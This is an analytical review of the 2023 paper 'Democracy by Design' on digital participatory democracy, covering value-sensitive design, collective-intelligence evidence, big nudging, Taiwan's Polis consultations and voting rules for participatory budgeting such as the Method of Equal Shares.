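# "Democracy by Design": the 2023 paper by Dirk Helbing and colleagues on digital tools for participatory democracy

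## The paper and its place in Helbing's work

Digital democracy is the use of digital technology in political participation and decision-making, from online consultation to voting. *Democracy by Design* (Helbing, Mahajan et al., 2023) surveys the field and argues that its tools should give citizens a larger part in public decisions instead of using their own data to steer them. Dirk Helbing is professor of computational social science at ETH Zurich, where eleven of his thirteen co-authors also worked. The other two are Regula Hänggli Fricker, a communication researcher at the University of Fribourg, and Evangelos Pournaras, a computer scientist at the University of Leeds.

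The *Journal of Computational Science* received the manuscript on 10 November 2022 and published it online on 15 May 2023. The paper contains no new data. The closest it comes to a method is a keyword search that found 140 articles, which the authors used to map how the field's topics shifted between 2003 and 2022. The rest covers opinion formation, voting, city planning, distributed ledgers (shared records kept on many computers, such as blockchains) and software assistants for citizens.

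"Democracy by Design" places all of this under "computational diplomacy", a young field that applies data analysis, computer models and game theory to negotiation and conflict resolution. This framing adds little beyond some advice to diplomats, such as using a voting method that protects minorities when a large group might dominate a small one.

In the abstract, the authors also promise a research agenda, but no section sets one out. Instead, they scatter recommendations over several sections. They recommend that developers add value-conscious assistants to participation platforms such as Decidim, that researchers study how people perceive streets whose use changes during the day, and that builders of distributed ledgers think about governance from the start. They do not rank these tasks or say what result would count as success.

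### Two ways to use the same data

"Democracy by Design" presents its central choice most plainly in its conclusion. Helbing and colleagues want societies to replace a "surveillance-based, data-driven, AI-controlled approach", which tries to optimise society by targeting people, with an "AI-supported co-evolving society", where technology helps people to innovate, coordinate and cooperate. Both societies measure a great deal and use AI, but they differ in who sets the goal and who gets the measurements. An operator who optimises society picks a target, collects data on individuals and changes what each of them sees or may do until the measurements move towards the target. In the society that Helbing and colleagues prefer, the people concerned receive the measurements and use them to adjust to one another.

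Helbing and his colleagues cite a German smart-city charter and a 2015 work by Helbing for the fully automated version, so the contrast is probably best read as a scale, with most real systems somewhere between the two ends.

Helbing and his colleagues take their main evidence that coordination can beat central control from traffic lights. A central plan falls short whenever traffic departs from the forecast, while lights that respond to short-term local predictions often do surprisingly well and keep working when one part fails. They expect the finding to extend to logistics, the world economy and democratic organisation. That is a long step, because people broadly agree on what better traffic is but disagree about the goals of politics. This disagreement also supports a better argument against optimisation than the traffic lights do. The paper touches on that argument, which is that a society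 has many goals and anyone who optimises for one of them neglects the others.

### Choosing designs by their values

To apply the contrast to actual software, Helbing and colleagues use value-sensitive design, which they also call design for values or value-based engineering. The designers first name a value they want to protect. At each decision, they list the options that would do roughly the same job and choose the one that best fits that value. They do this every time because a system is the product of many such choices, and each one can weaken the value slightly. Helbing and colleagues add that citizens should take part in the choosing, and that anyone who builds a model for a public body should disclose what its assumptions mean for democratic values.

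In an invented example, a city wants to know how riders rate each bus line on average. One design sends every rating to a central server along with the rider's name and journeys. In another, the riders' phones add up the ratings among themselves and send only the total. Both designs produce the same average, so a city that wants to protect privacy chooses the second. It then decides who may see the averages, and so on. However, sharing only totals also makes it harder to catch a rider who submits fifty ratings, so privacy conflicts with equality. The method does not settle such a conflict because it assumes a single value and options that are otherwise equivalent.

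The paper gives two lists of values. The Amsterdam Institute for Advanced Metropolitan Solutions contributed equality, inclusivity and freedom of choice, together with practical demands such as decentralisation, separation of powers, user-owned platforms, minimal data collection and a kind of Hippocratic oath for IT professionals. A longer list comes from a 2021 article on smart cities by Helbing and others. It has human dignity, privacy and self-determination; health and the environment; safety and security; happiness and well-being; justice, fairness and equality; and peace, consensus, solidarity, resilience and sustainability. Helbing and colleagues call this list incomplete and do not rank its roughly seventeen values, so designers have no procedure for resolving conflicts between them.

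Even if people agree on one value, they face a harder problem because nobody yet knows well which design choices produce which democratic effects. Participants in a 2022 workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden made this problem the core of *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a research programme for the field. The parts of a platform interact with one another and with users, so the effect of one choice depends on the others, and what works in a small group may fail among millions. The participants judge research "still rather far" from the understanding designers need.

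The workshop's participants cite the Conference on the Future of Europe as a cautionary example. This EU consultation reached more than 650,000 people and drew over 52,000 active participants on Decidim, in 24 languages. The technology worked at that scale, but most participants could only write and endorse comments, outsiders could not easily trace how the comments turned into the 49 final proposals, and no clear legislative response followed. The workshop's participants therefore want developers to replace trial and error with formal models, behavioural experiments and observational studies. They also want confidence in a tool before anyone deploys it at scale, because a failed process reduces trust, and democracies already have too little of it.

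This objection seriously weakens the 2023 argument. A designer can often tell which option is better for privacy by checking where the data go, but inclusion and legitimacy have to be measured. Helbing and colleagues can reply that they never claimed a finished science, since they call their paper a preliminary summary and write that digital tools are no panacea. They can add that citizens who help with the design will catch some failures that a model misses, and that waiting for a full theory also has drawbacks, because platforms with other values built in are already running. The best reply, though, is to do the experiments, and members of the group have since done some with voting rules in the Swiss city of Aarau.

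### Collective intelligence and its conditions

The authors defend participation as a right, but they also expect it to produce better decisions. Here they rely on collective intelligence, by which they mean that a combination of several people's solutions often beats the best individual one, especially on complex problems of which each person sees only a part. This does not happen by itself. They recommend a procedure from a 2022 chapter by Helbing and Carina Hausladen, another of the fourteen authors:

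1. *Independent exploration.* People look for information and solutions separately, without outside manipulation.
2. *Information exchange.* They tell one another what they have found.
3. *Integration.* They deliberate and combine the solutions into new ones.
4. *Voting.* The people whom the problem affects choose the best combined solution.

The order of the steps matters because if people exchanged views before searching on their own, many would copy the earliest or most loudly promoted proposal, and the group would have fewer ideas to combine. If they voted before combining the proposals, they could choose only among the original ones. According to Helbing and colleagues, most participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget, already follows similar steps.

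Independent search protects diversity, which the authors treat as a precondition of collective intelligence. They give no formula, but for numerical guesses there is a standard one. If people guess a quantity whose true value is $\theta$, and $x_i$ is each person's guess and $\bar{x}$ the average of the $n$ guesses, then

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

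In words, the squared error of the group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their guesses. Suppose a bridge will cost 90 million francs, and one person guesses 70 million and another 100 million. Their average, 85 million, is closer than either guess. If both had guessed 100 million, averaging would not have helped. But the formula applies only to guesses at a number. A town choosing between a playground and a bus shelter has no correct number to guess, so the claim that diversity improves such a choice needs other support.

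"Democracy by Design" argues that social media often reduce diversity, and it proposes a remedy based on a 2022 model by Helbing and his co-author Andrea Musso. In the model, the shape of a network affects how many different behaviours survive in it. Tightly clustered networks, in which a person's contacts also know one another, usually sustain more diversity than an unstructured population. Networks in which a few people have a great many links typically sustain less, intuitively because one person's behaviour can then reach nearly everyone. Musso and Helbing capture this effect in a "structural diversity index". In the paper's example, the index rises substantially when every person drops the link to their best-connected neighbour, much as social media users might unfollow extremely popular accounts.

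The example is a calculation on a small drawn network, and it leaves out a drawback. Well-connected people often carry ideas between clusters, so cutting them off may help people search independently but make it harder for them to share what they find. The authors are careful to say that more diversity does not mean more polarisation. They use "diversity" for a spread of views over many subjects and "polarisation" for a population split over one.

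Their other condition is an equal voice, for which they cite experimental evidence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group a battery of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and bargaining over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor, which they named *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation among 40 groups in the first study and 44% among 152 groups in the second. Some groups wore badges that recorded who spoke, and among these, *c* tended to be lower where speaking turns were more unequally distributed (r = −.41, p = .01).

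On this basis, Helbing and colleagues describe equal turn-taking as "a crucial factor determining the performance of human groups". This claim is stronger than the result supports. The correlation between inequality of turns and *c* was −.41, so the two share about 17% of their variation. Woolley and colleagues observed how groups talked and did not assign any of them to talk equally, so more people may have something to say in a capable group. When they put turn-taking, the share of women and social sensitivity (skill at reading emotions from pictures of eyes) into one regression, only social sensitivity was statistically significant. Also, *c* measures a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks, compared with other groups, which is different from beating the best individual solution.

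Psychologists have since argued over whether *c* exists. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), a meta-analysis by Riedl, Woolley and three others, pools 22 of the team's own studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It reports strong support for a general factor and finds that the way a group works together predicts the factor better than the members' skill does. Helbing and colleagues also cite this result. However, in *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt to reproduce *c* by researchers with ties to Woolley had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect the main correlations reliably.

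On turn-taking in particular, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, recorded 85 students in 29 groups. The correlation between inequality of turns and group score was .19 (p = .33), which if anything points the wrong way. With so few groups the 95% interval runs from roughly −.19 to .52, so it excludes the 2010 estimate but allows a weak effect in the same direction. (The 2021 review almost certainly counts these same 29 groups, under an unpublished thesis by Rowe, so they are one failed replication and not two.)

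In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025), Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues name another independent team, Bates and Gupta, that found no significant link with turn-taking. They also report that Graf-Drasch and colleagues found *c* only for well-structured tasks, which have a single correct solution. This second finding matters more for politics because few items on a city council's agenda have such a solution.

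There is little evidence for equal turn-taking in solving puzzles, and even less in making public decisions. But Helbing and colleagues also give a normative reason for an equal voice, that equality is a core constitutional principle, reflected in "one person one vote". Readers who accept this reason can support an equal voice without relying on the laboratory result.

### From the 2015 comment to the 2026 handbook

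By 2023 Helbing had been making this case for eight years. In 2015 he and Pournaras published a comment in *Nature* titled "Build digital democracy". In the Digital Manifesto, included in his 2019 collection *Towards Digital Enlightenment*, he and eight co-authors asked whether democracy would survive big data and AI. They also warned against "big nudging", the use of personal data to steer each individual's choices. His book *Next Civilization* (2021) covers both digital democracy and "socio-ecological finance", and its subtitle already refers to upgrading society by digital means.

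Meanwhile, grants had turned the essays into a research programme with staff. The Swiss National Science Foundation supported Helbing, Hänggli Fricker, Pournaras and Joshua Yang through a project on innovations in decision-making. A European Research Council grant, "Co-Evolving City Life", supported seven of the other authors, and a second EU project supported one more. The Singapore-ETH Centre supported the remaining two through a module on "semantic urban elements", which is also the topic of a subsection in the paper. The funding probably explains much of the paper's unevenness, since the survey covers the topics of the group's projects.

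In *Repairing, Reviving, and Upgrading Democracies in the Age of AI* (2025), Helbing and Mahajan restated the programme more pessimistically. They argue that recent technological and institutional shifts have already undermined decentralised decision-making, transparent flows of information and the ability of democracies to correct their own mistakes. Upgrading now comes third, after repair, which means restoring safeguards such as the rule of law and checks and balances, and revival, which means strengthening public deliberation, civic trust and proportional representation. The upgrade includes the digital tools of the 2023 paper and large language models.

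The paper is also chapter 6 of a handbook edited by Pournaras, Srijoni Majumdar, Hausladen and Helbing. In the introduction, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026, *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*) present 34 chapters by 59 authors from 12 countries. The handbook's five parts cover collective intelligence, deliberation, self-governing communities, the problems of parliaments and regulators, and the philosophy and culture of democracy.

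The editors begin with ten design challenges for AI systems that help to govern societies. Some concern what the systems can do:

- Computing power has outrun data transmission, and models with many parameters can be biased and hard to interpret.
- Some problems are undecidable or unpredictable in principle.
- Machine learning copes badly with systems full of delays, network effects and extreme events.

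Others concern the aims that people give to the systems:

- No established science tells anyone what to optimise a society for.
- Automation suits factories better than cities, where human agency matters.
- The pursuit of predictability favours control and tempts operators to manipulate behaviour.
- Data-driven government tends to neglect what it cannot measure, such as friendship, trust and freedom.

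The last group concerns people and their rights:

- Nobody can understand a socio-technical system from its technology alone.
- Top-down control undermines the innovation that participation can bring.
- Designers have often ignored ethics, human rights and human dignity.

The ten challenges vary a lot in force. The editors invoke Gödel and Turing, whose theorems rule out a general procedure for certain formal questions but have little bearing on whether software can help divide a city's budget tolerably well. The point about optimisation is much stronger, and it supports the 2023 paper's contrast better than the traffic lights did. On ethics, the editors cite the 2023 paper as a source on design for values. Together, the challenges come closer to an agenda than anything in that paper, although the editors mostly don't say which experiments would remove the obstacles they name.

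The treatment of AI changed most between 2023 and 2026. Helbing and colleagues submitted their manuscript about three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and they do not discuss language models. They describe AI as a threat, as a filter for fake news that they distrust, or as decentralised software inside a citizen's assistant. The handbook devotes a whole part to language models and social media in deliberation, and in one chapter Veri and colleagues ask whether such models can represent the arguments in a debate coherently. The editors' introduction no longer mentions computational diplomacy. The contributors now also include political scientists, lawyers, artists and practitioners from Consul, an open-source participation platform. Helbing and colleagues had mainly laboratory studies of voting to cite in 2023, but Pournaras can now draw on the experience of Aarau and several Polish cities.

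## Engineered consent or open deliberation: big nudging and Taiwan's Polis consultations

Before Helbing and colleagues recommend any tool for deliberation, they ask what people need in order to hold opinions of their own. They start from Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the freedom to hold opinions without interference and to seek, receive and pass on information. From this right they derive three conditions:

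1. *Access to information.* People can find the relevant information with reasonable effort and can recognise the facts as facts.
2. *No manipulation.* They can form an opinion without anyone manipulating them in the process.
3. *A voice.* They have enough suitable opportunities to express the opinion, without censorship or fear of punishment.

Helbing and colleagues read the condition about voice broadly, to mean that algorithms should neither amplify nor suppress opinions, so that opinions reach the public more or less proportionally. Besides the research on turn-taking, they cite complexity science, which has found many systems where symmetrical interactions lead to the best overall state and lopsided ones can leave everyone stuck in a worse one. The condition gives a platform's owner little guidance, because a site with more posts than anyone can read must show some first, and every order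 favours somebody. Showing the newest posts first favours people who post often, while showing the most liked first favours the majority.

### Misinformation and AI filters

False information undermines the condition about access, and Helbing and colleagues sort the possible responses into four types. A passive response is to ignore the people who spread a falsehood, which avoids publicising it, but it may spread anyway. A reactive response is to correct the falsehood afterwards. A pre-active response is to prepare people in advance, for instance by showing them a weakened version of the falsehood, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. Helbing and colleagues warn that both correcting and pre-empting falsehoods can backfire and weaken social cohesion. They prefer the proactive response, which is to teach digital literacy, though they admit that it is slow.

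Helbing and colleagues call AI filters for suspected fake news tempting but object that they amount to censorship, that nobody can see what information disappears, and that much of it may be true. They give no numbers for this last point. Suppose 1% of a million posts are false, and a filter catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the true ones. It deletes 9,000 false posts and 49,500 true ones, so about 85% of the deleted posts are true. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of true posts, it deletes 990 of them. More accurate filters would therefore weaken the objection about error but not the one about secrecy.

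As alternatives, Helbing and colleagues suggest referring users to crowd-sourced content such as Wikipedia, or letting communities elect competent moderators. These moderators would also delete posts, but users could vote them out.

### Big nudging and the defence of nudging

A nudge changes how options are presented to people without forbidding any of them. A city that wants fewer car journeys might list the bus first in everyone's route planner. Big nudging uses personal data to tailor nudges to each person. The same city might infer from purchases and journeys that one resident responds to savings and another to what the neighbours do, and send each a different message.

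The argument against big nudging comes mainly from the Digital Manifesto, which Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017) first published in German in 2015 and then in *Scientific American* as *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* The 2023 paper adds a short history. Edward Bernays, who wrote *Propaganda*, held that experts could engineer public consent, and they can now use personal data to do it person by person. Helbing and colleagues think this could make the method much more effective and elections easier to manipulate. Because it could be misused, they doubt anyone should try to engineer consent in future, and they recommend deliberative procedures that can promote consensus.

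Besides the risk of misuse by bad governments, the Manifesto gives several arguments against big nudging even by good ones. One is the difficulty of choosing what to optimise a society for. Interventions also have side effects. For example, health insurers who hand out fitness bracelets to prevent heart disease may end up paying for more hip operations. Control of the system could pass to criminals, or to a government that stays in office by nudging undecided voters. Collective intelligence also requires people to search independently, which they no longer do if algorithms shape what everyone looks for.

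The Manifesto, which has nine authors, describes big nudging as close to remote control and also as unable to solve social problems. These claims seem to conflict, but they can both be true if an operator can change what individuals do but cannot predict the combined effect. However, in a box under his own name, Helbing also argues that 60% of results in psychology are not reproducible. If so, that is a reason to doubt that nudging can control individuals so closely.

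Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge* with the economist Richard Thaler, gives the standard defence of nudging. In *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), he argues that every choice is presented in some arrangement, so it is pointless to object to nudging as such, and people can reasonably object only to particular nudges. For example, a cafeteria has to put some dish at eye level, and a form has to treat an unticked box in some way. He repeats the argument in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1* (2025).

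Helbing's reply in the Manifesto discusses Thaler's favourite example, satellite navigation. The driver turns the device on, enters the destination, chooses among several routes and can turn it off. Helbing approves of this but says that big nudging works in quite a different spirit. He would accept big nudging only if it had a solid scientific basis, transparency, ethical evaluation and democratic control, and if the people concerned had the last word.

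This greatly narrows the dispute. Sunstein concedes that manipulative nudges can undermine autonomy and dignity, especially when people have not consented to them, so both sides object to secret, personalised steering. They still disagree about defaults, where I think Sunstein has the stronger argument. Navigation works because the driver has already chosen a destination, but a default is for people who have not chosen, so someone else has to choose for them. The reply about navigation leaves open who that should be.

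### How strong is hidden influence?

The evidence on whether steering works has changed since 2015. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants. They found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which later analyses give as 0.43, and moderate publication bias, meaning that journals print successes more readily than failures. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged the bias severe. After they corrected for it, the average fell to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. The data supported an average of zero and an average above zero about equally, so their title is accurate. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used another correction and got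 an average of −0.01.

Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. According to a reanalysis in Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), both corrections assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around the average. Because 91% of the observed effects are positive, this assumption implies a large number of unpublished negative results. The data would fit equally well if most nudges had almost no effect and a few had large ones. Even in the corrected models, effects vary widely between nudges.

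The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of missing studies by examining all 126 experiments run by two American nudge units. Dung (2025) reports in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* that these nudges changed behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in the academic literature. The typical government nudge probably has a small but real effect.

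This evidence doesn't test big nudging directly, since defaults, reminders and similar nudges mostly treat everyone the same, but it does bear on secrecy. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) cites research in which people responded to a nudge just as much when the experimenters disclosed it. Their response depended on whether they already wanted the option.

Conversation with AI comes closer to the danger described in the Manifesto, because a chatbot can adapt its arguments to each person. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot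 argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

These results make the 2023 paper's demand for proportional voice look more important than its warning about hidden nudges. A shift of one point in eight weeks is far from remote control, though it could decide a close election, and the Manifesto did predict that large shifts of opinion would come slowly. Open argument had a bigger effect. The condition against manipulation hardly covers it, because people who know that someone is trying to persuade them can argue back or leave. The condition about voice covers it better, because a company whose chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people can put its own case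 to all of them at once, and no citizen can do the same.

The moral objection to secret steering still applies if nudges are weak, because a government that secretly steers its citizens escapes democratic control even when few of them respond. Dung argues that weakness reduces the benefits of nudges more than it reduces the moral reasons against them.

### How Polis turns votes into groups

Helbing and colleagues recommend open deliberation instead, and their example is Polis, the open-source consultation software that vTaiwan uses. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and the software maps who votes alike. Participants who dislike a statement can vote against it or write a better one, but they cannot reply to it. According to the online magazine Democracy Technologies, the lack of replies leaves trolls little room to disrupt the debate.

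An invented example with six voters and four statements shows the calculation. A plus means agree and a minus means disagree.

| Statement | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Voter 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Uber | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| Let anyone drive for Uber | + | + | + | + | − | − |
| Register private cars that carry passengers | + | + | + | − | + | + |
| Let fares rise with demand | + | + | + | + | + | − |

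The software treats each voter's column as a list of numbers, with +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. Lists covering hundreds of statements can't be drawn on a screen, so the software uses principal component analysis to place the voters on a two-dimensional map. The first axis is the direction along which the voters differ most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation. Here the first axis accounts for about 73% of the variation and mostly reflects the two statements about whether Uber may operate. Along this axis, voters 1 to 4 fall on one side and voters 5 and 6 on the other.

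The *k*-means algorithm then sorts the voters into groups. It places *k* centres on the map, assigns each voter to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its voters, and repeats the last two steps until no voter changes group. With *k* = 2, it separates voters 1 to 4 from voters 5 and 6.

Taking the groups into account can change which statement ranks highest. Registration and flexible fares tie at five votes out of six. But registration has the support of three-quarters of the larger group and all of the smaller one, while flexible fares have the support of all of the larger group and only half of the smaller one. If we multiply the shares, registration scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and flexible fares score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A participant who wants a high score has to write something the other side can accept, and a large group cannot win by numbers alone.

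The map can hide some weaknesses in the method. The *k*-means algorithm divides people into *k* groups even if their opinions form one continuous cloud. Vague statements also win agreement across groups, because each side can read its own wishes into them. Participants choose whether to take part, so even a clear pattern among them may not hold for the public, although Helbing and colleagues write that Polis offers "statistically significant insights".

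Polis is also choice architecture. According to Democracy Technologies, it gives more visibility to statements that win support across groups and hides divisive ones. Strictly speaking, this breaks the rule that algorithms should not amplify or suppress opinions, and it supports Sunstein's claim that no arrangement is neutral. A defender of Polis would have to argue that it steers people towards agreement in general rather than towards a particular answer, and that everyone can inspect the code and see the map. I find this argument fairly convincing, but it justifies Polis as a good nudge rather than as a neutral tool.

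### Uber and the 80% figure

vTaiwan grew out of the Sunflower Movement, the protests of 2014 against a law that would have tied Taiwan's economy more closely to China's. At the end of that year the minister Jaclyn Tsai attended a hackathon run by g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, and asked them to build a neutral platform for large-scale deliberation. In the process that they designed, Polis comes before the decisive meeting. Once a rough consensus has emerged online, officials and other stakeholders meet face to face, with a live stream for the public, and draft recommendations.

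The first test, in August 2015, concerned Uber, according to *vTaiwan*, a case study by the Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis. Democracy Technologies recounts that participants began in two camps, for and against the company, and that the camp against it grew far larger. As people rewrote their statements, both camps came to support fair competition between Uber and the taxi firms. They agreed that private passenger vehicles should be registered and that the government should set up "a fair regulatory regime". Richard Bartlett reports in *How Taiwan Solved the "Uber Problem"* (2016) that 95% of participants, across all groups, wanted the government to use the occasion to push taxi firms towards Uber's quality of service. The government later issued new regulations that drew on the consensus.

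The statement about a fair regime is so vague that a taxi driver and an Uber driver can both vote for it and mean opposite things. The consultation clearly produced something useful on registration, which is a specific duty that an official can write into a rule.

Helbing and colleagues then generalise, writing that 80% of the topics discussed led to "decisive and successful government action". The figure comes from vTaiwan's own website. Democracy Technologies reports that the site listed 26 issues between 2015 and 2018 and claimed that 80% of them, or about 21, had led to some decisive action. The 2023 paper omits the number of issues and the dates, and it adds the word "successful", which the count does not support. The count also does not show how often the government did what the participants had agreed on, or what it would have done without them.

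Jason Hsu, one of vTaiwan's co-creators, later said that no major decision had used the platform since 2018. The paper's best example was therefore at least five years old when the paper appeared. The Computational Democracy Project stresses that officials from the responsible agencies must take part in a consultation. However, they do not have to follow its result, and one policymaker called vTaiwan "a tiger without teeth".

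Defenders can fairly reply that vTaiwan had a narrow purpose. It dealt with digital questions on which ordinary lawmaking had stalled, and it shaped rules on matters from e-scooters to financial technology. The Computational Democracy Project gives its size as more than 200,000, but that seems to be the length of a mailing list, which is a poor measure of how many people deliberated. Defenders also point to Join, a government platform where citizens can petition to put matters on the agenda. By the project's count, more than half of Taiwan's population has interacted with Join, and Democracy Technologies notes that it reaches older and less technically minded users and covers subjects such as drunk driving and child abuse. Join is good evidence that Taiwanese citizens want to take part online, but it is weaker evidence for Polis, because a petition gathers supporters on one side and does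 not look for agreement between groups.

### Deliberation with AI

In 2023 Taiwan's digital ministry returned to Polis for "Alignment Assemblies", which asked citizens which AI risks worried them most, and Finland started its own Polis consultation, citing the Uber case as inspiration. Language models have since begun to help combine opinions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had a model draft a group statement from participants' written views and revise it after their criticism. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Language models also out-persuaded the debate champions, so it matters who writes the model's instructions and whether participants can reject the draft.

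The largest recent trial in a single community took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas for the area's future, and software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped to summarise the results. More than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. But a local government cannot pay for over 2,000 popular ideas, and residents who click "agree" don't have to say which ideas they would give up to get another.

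## Voting rules: participatory budgeting in Aarau

A vote on a fixed budget forces residents to give up some ideas to pay for others, and the same ballots can produce very different winners depending on how the city counts them. Helbing and colleagues note that the debate about digital voting has focused on electronic IDs and the end of paper ballots, but they consider the choice of voting rule "probably more important". The comparison is slightly unfair, because no voting rule can fix a hacked election, but even a city with a perfectly secure ballot has to decide how to count the votes.

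Participatory budgeting is a good way to test this claim because cities can change its rules without changing a constitution. It began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, and by 2019 Europe alone had more than 5,000 schemes. Helbing and colleagues credit it with making budgets more transparent and weakening clientelism, the exchange of public money for political support. Most cities count the votes with the Greedy rule, which funds projects in order of popularity until the money runs out.

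### Ballot formats and aggregation rules

A voting system has two parts that a city can choose separately. The ballot format (the "input method" in the 2023 paper) determines how voters can express their preferences, for instance by approving projects, ranking them or giving them points. The aggregation rule then selects the winning projects from the ballots.

In quadratic voting, each voter receives a stock of credits, and casting *n* votes for one proposal uses *n*² credits. With 100 credits, a voter can cast ten votes for a single proposal or five votes for each of four. The first vote for a proposal uses 1 credit and the tenth uses 19, so concentrating votes makes sense only for people who care a great deal about that proposal. A minority with strong preferences can therefore outvote a nearly indifferent majority.

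The main weakness is that voters can cooperate to get around the rule that each extra vote for a proposal takes more credits than the last. Suppose two people have 100 credits each and care about different proposals. Acting alone, each casts ten votes for their own proposal. If they agree to cast seven votes each for both proposals, each person uses 98 credits and each proposal gets 14 votes. A person with two accounts can do the same without a partner. Pournaras (2025) concedes more generally in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that ballots of this kind are open to manipulation.

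The Nash product, which comes from the theory of bargaining, belongs to the aggregation side. It multiplies together what each person gains from an outcome:

$$\prod_i \bigl(U_i(b)-U_i(d)\bigr)$$

Here $U_i(b)$ is the utility of person $i$ under the bargain $b$, and $U_i(d)$ is their utility if there is no agreement. The rule selects the outcome with the largest product. If one person gains nothing, the product is zero, so the rule favours outcomes that give everyone something. Helbing and colleagues cite a laboratory comparison of five aggregation rules in which participants preferred the Nash product when they looked at sets of winning projects, but preferred the rule that maximises total utility when they read descriptions of the rules.

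"Democracy by Design" recommends quadratic voting to diplomats as a way to protect minorities. It also advises them to choose an aggregation rule that fulfils at least one of each citizen's preferences, because one study found that such a rule raised participation. The Nash product also rewards fulfilling at least one preference per citizen, but the paper does not recommend it by name. The advice on quadratic voting looks risky because diplomats routinely form blocs and trade support, and this kind of cooperation defeats the rule that each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last.

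### How Equal Shares spends a budget

Aarau combined cumulative voting, in which each person distributes a fixed number of points, with the Method of Equal Shares, which Dominik Peters, Grzegorz Pierczyński and Piotr Skowron proposed for participatory budgeting in 2021. The city used neither quadratic voting nor the Nash product. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) explains the Method of Equal Shares as a series of purchases by coalitions of voters. Each voter receives an equal share of the budget, on paper only. The rule discards any project that its supporters cannot afford together, buys the one whose supporters can split the cost most evenly, deducts what they paid from their shares, and repeats.

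Suppose nine voters share a budget of 90. Five of them approve projects A and B, which cost 45 each, and the other four approve project C, which costs 36. The Greedy rule funds A and B with five votes each, which uses the whole budget and leaves the other four voters with nothing. Equal Shares gives each voter 10. A and B are tied, so the city needs a tie-break to decide which goes first. If it is A, its five supporters pay 9 each and have 5 left between them, which is too little for B. The four supporters of C also pay 9 each, so every voter gets one project they approved.

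If each approved project is worth one unit of utility to a voter, A and B produce 10 units in total, while A and C produce 9. The Nash product is 0 for A and B and 1 for A and C. In this case the Greedy rule produces more total utility, while Equal Shares gives every voter at least one project they approved.

To compare projects in general, the rule looks for the lowest price $q$ per unit of utility at which the supporters can cover the cost $c_p$ of project $p$:

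$$c_p=\sum_i \min\bigl(q\,u_i(p),\,b_i\bigr)$$

Here $u_i(p)$ is voter $i$'s utility from the project and $b_i$ is the money that voter has left. Cities usually set the utility equal to the project's cost, multiplied by the voter's points if the ballot uses points. In the example this gives $q = 1/5$ for A and $q = 1/4$ for C, so the rule selects A first.

Equal Shares has spent only 81 of the 90. To use more of the money, cities add a completion step. Aarau used a version of "Add1", which repeatedly raises every voter's notional share by one unit and reruns the rule, stopping before the winners cost more than the real budget. B is still too expensive, but suppose the ballot also includes D, a bench that costs 9 and has three supporters. With shares of 10, these three have only 3 left between them after paying for A or C. With shares of 12, they have 9 left and can buy the bench, bringing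 the total cost to exactly 90.

### The Zurich experiment

Before Aarau voted, members of the group tested both parts of a voting system in the laboratory. For *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), Yang, Hausladen and colleagues asked 180 students in Zurich to divide an imaginary 60,000 francs among 24 projects. The projects were spread evenly across four districts and three topics. The students could earn up to 20 francs extra, depending on how much of the money went to projects they had chosen. Each student voted six times, using a different ballot format each time.

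| Ballot format | Projects supported, on average | Students' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Approve any number | 10.6 | Easiest, but least recommended |
| Approve five | 5.0 | Less expressive than the formats below with rankings or 10 points |
| Distribute 5 points | 3.5 | Hardest |
| Distribute 10 points | 5.2 | Expressive; third in the recommendations |
| Rank five | 5.0 | Easy and expressive; among the two most recommended |
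| Distribute 10 points over five chosen projects | 4.7 | Expressive; among the two most recommended |

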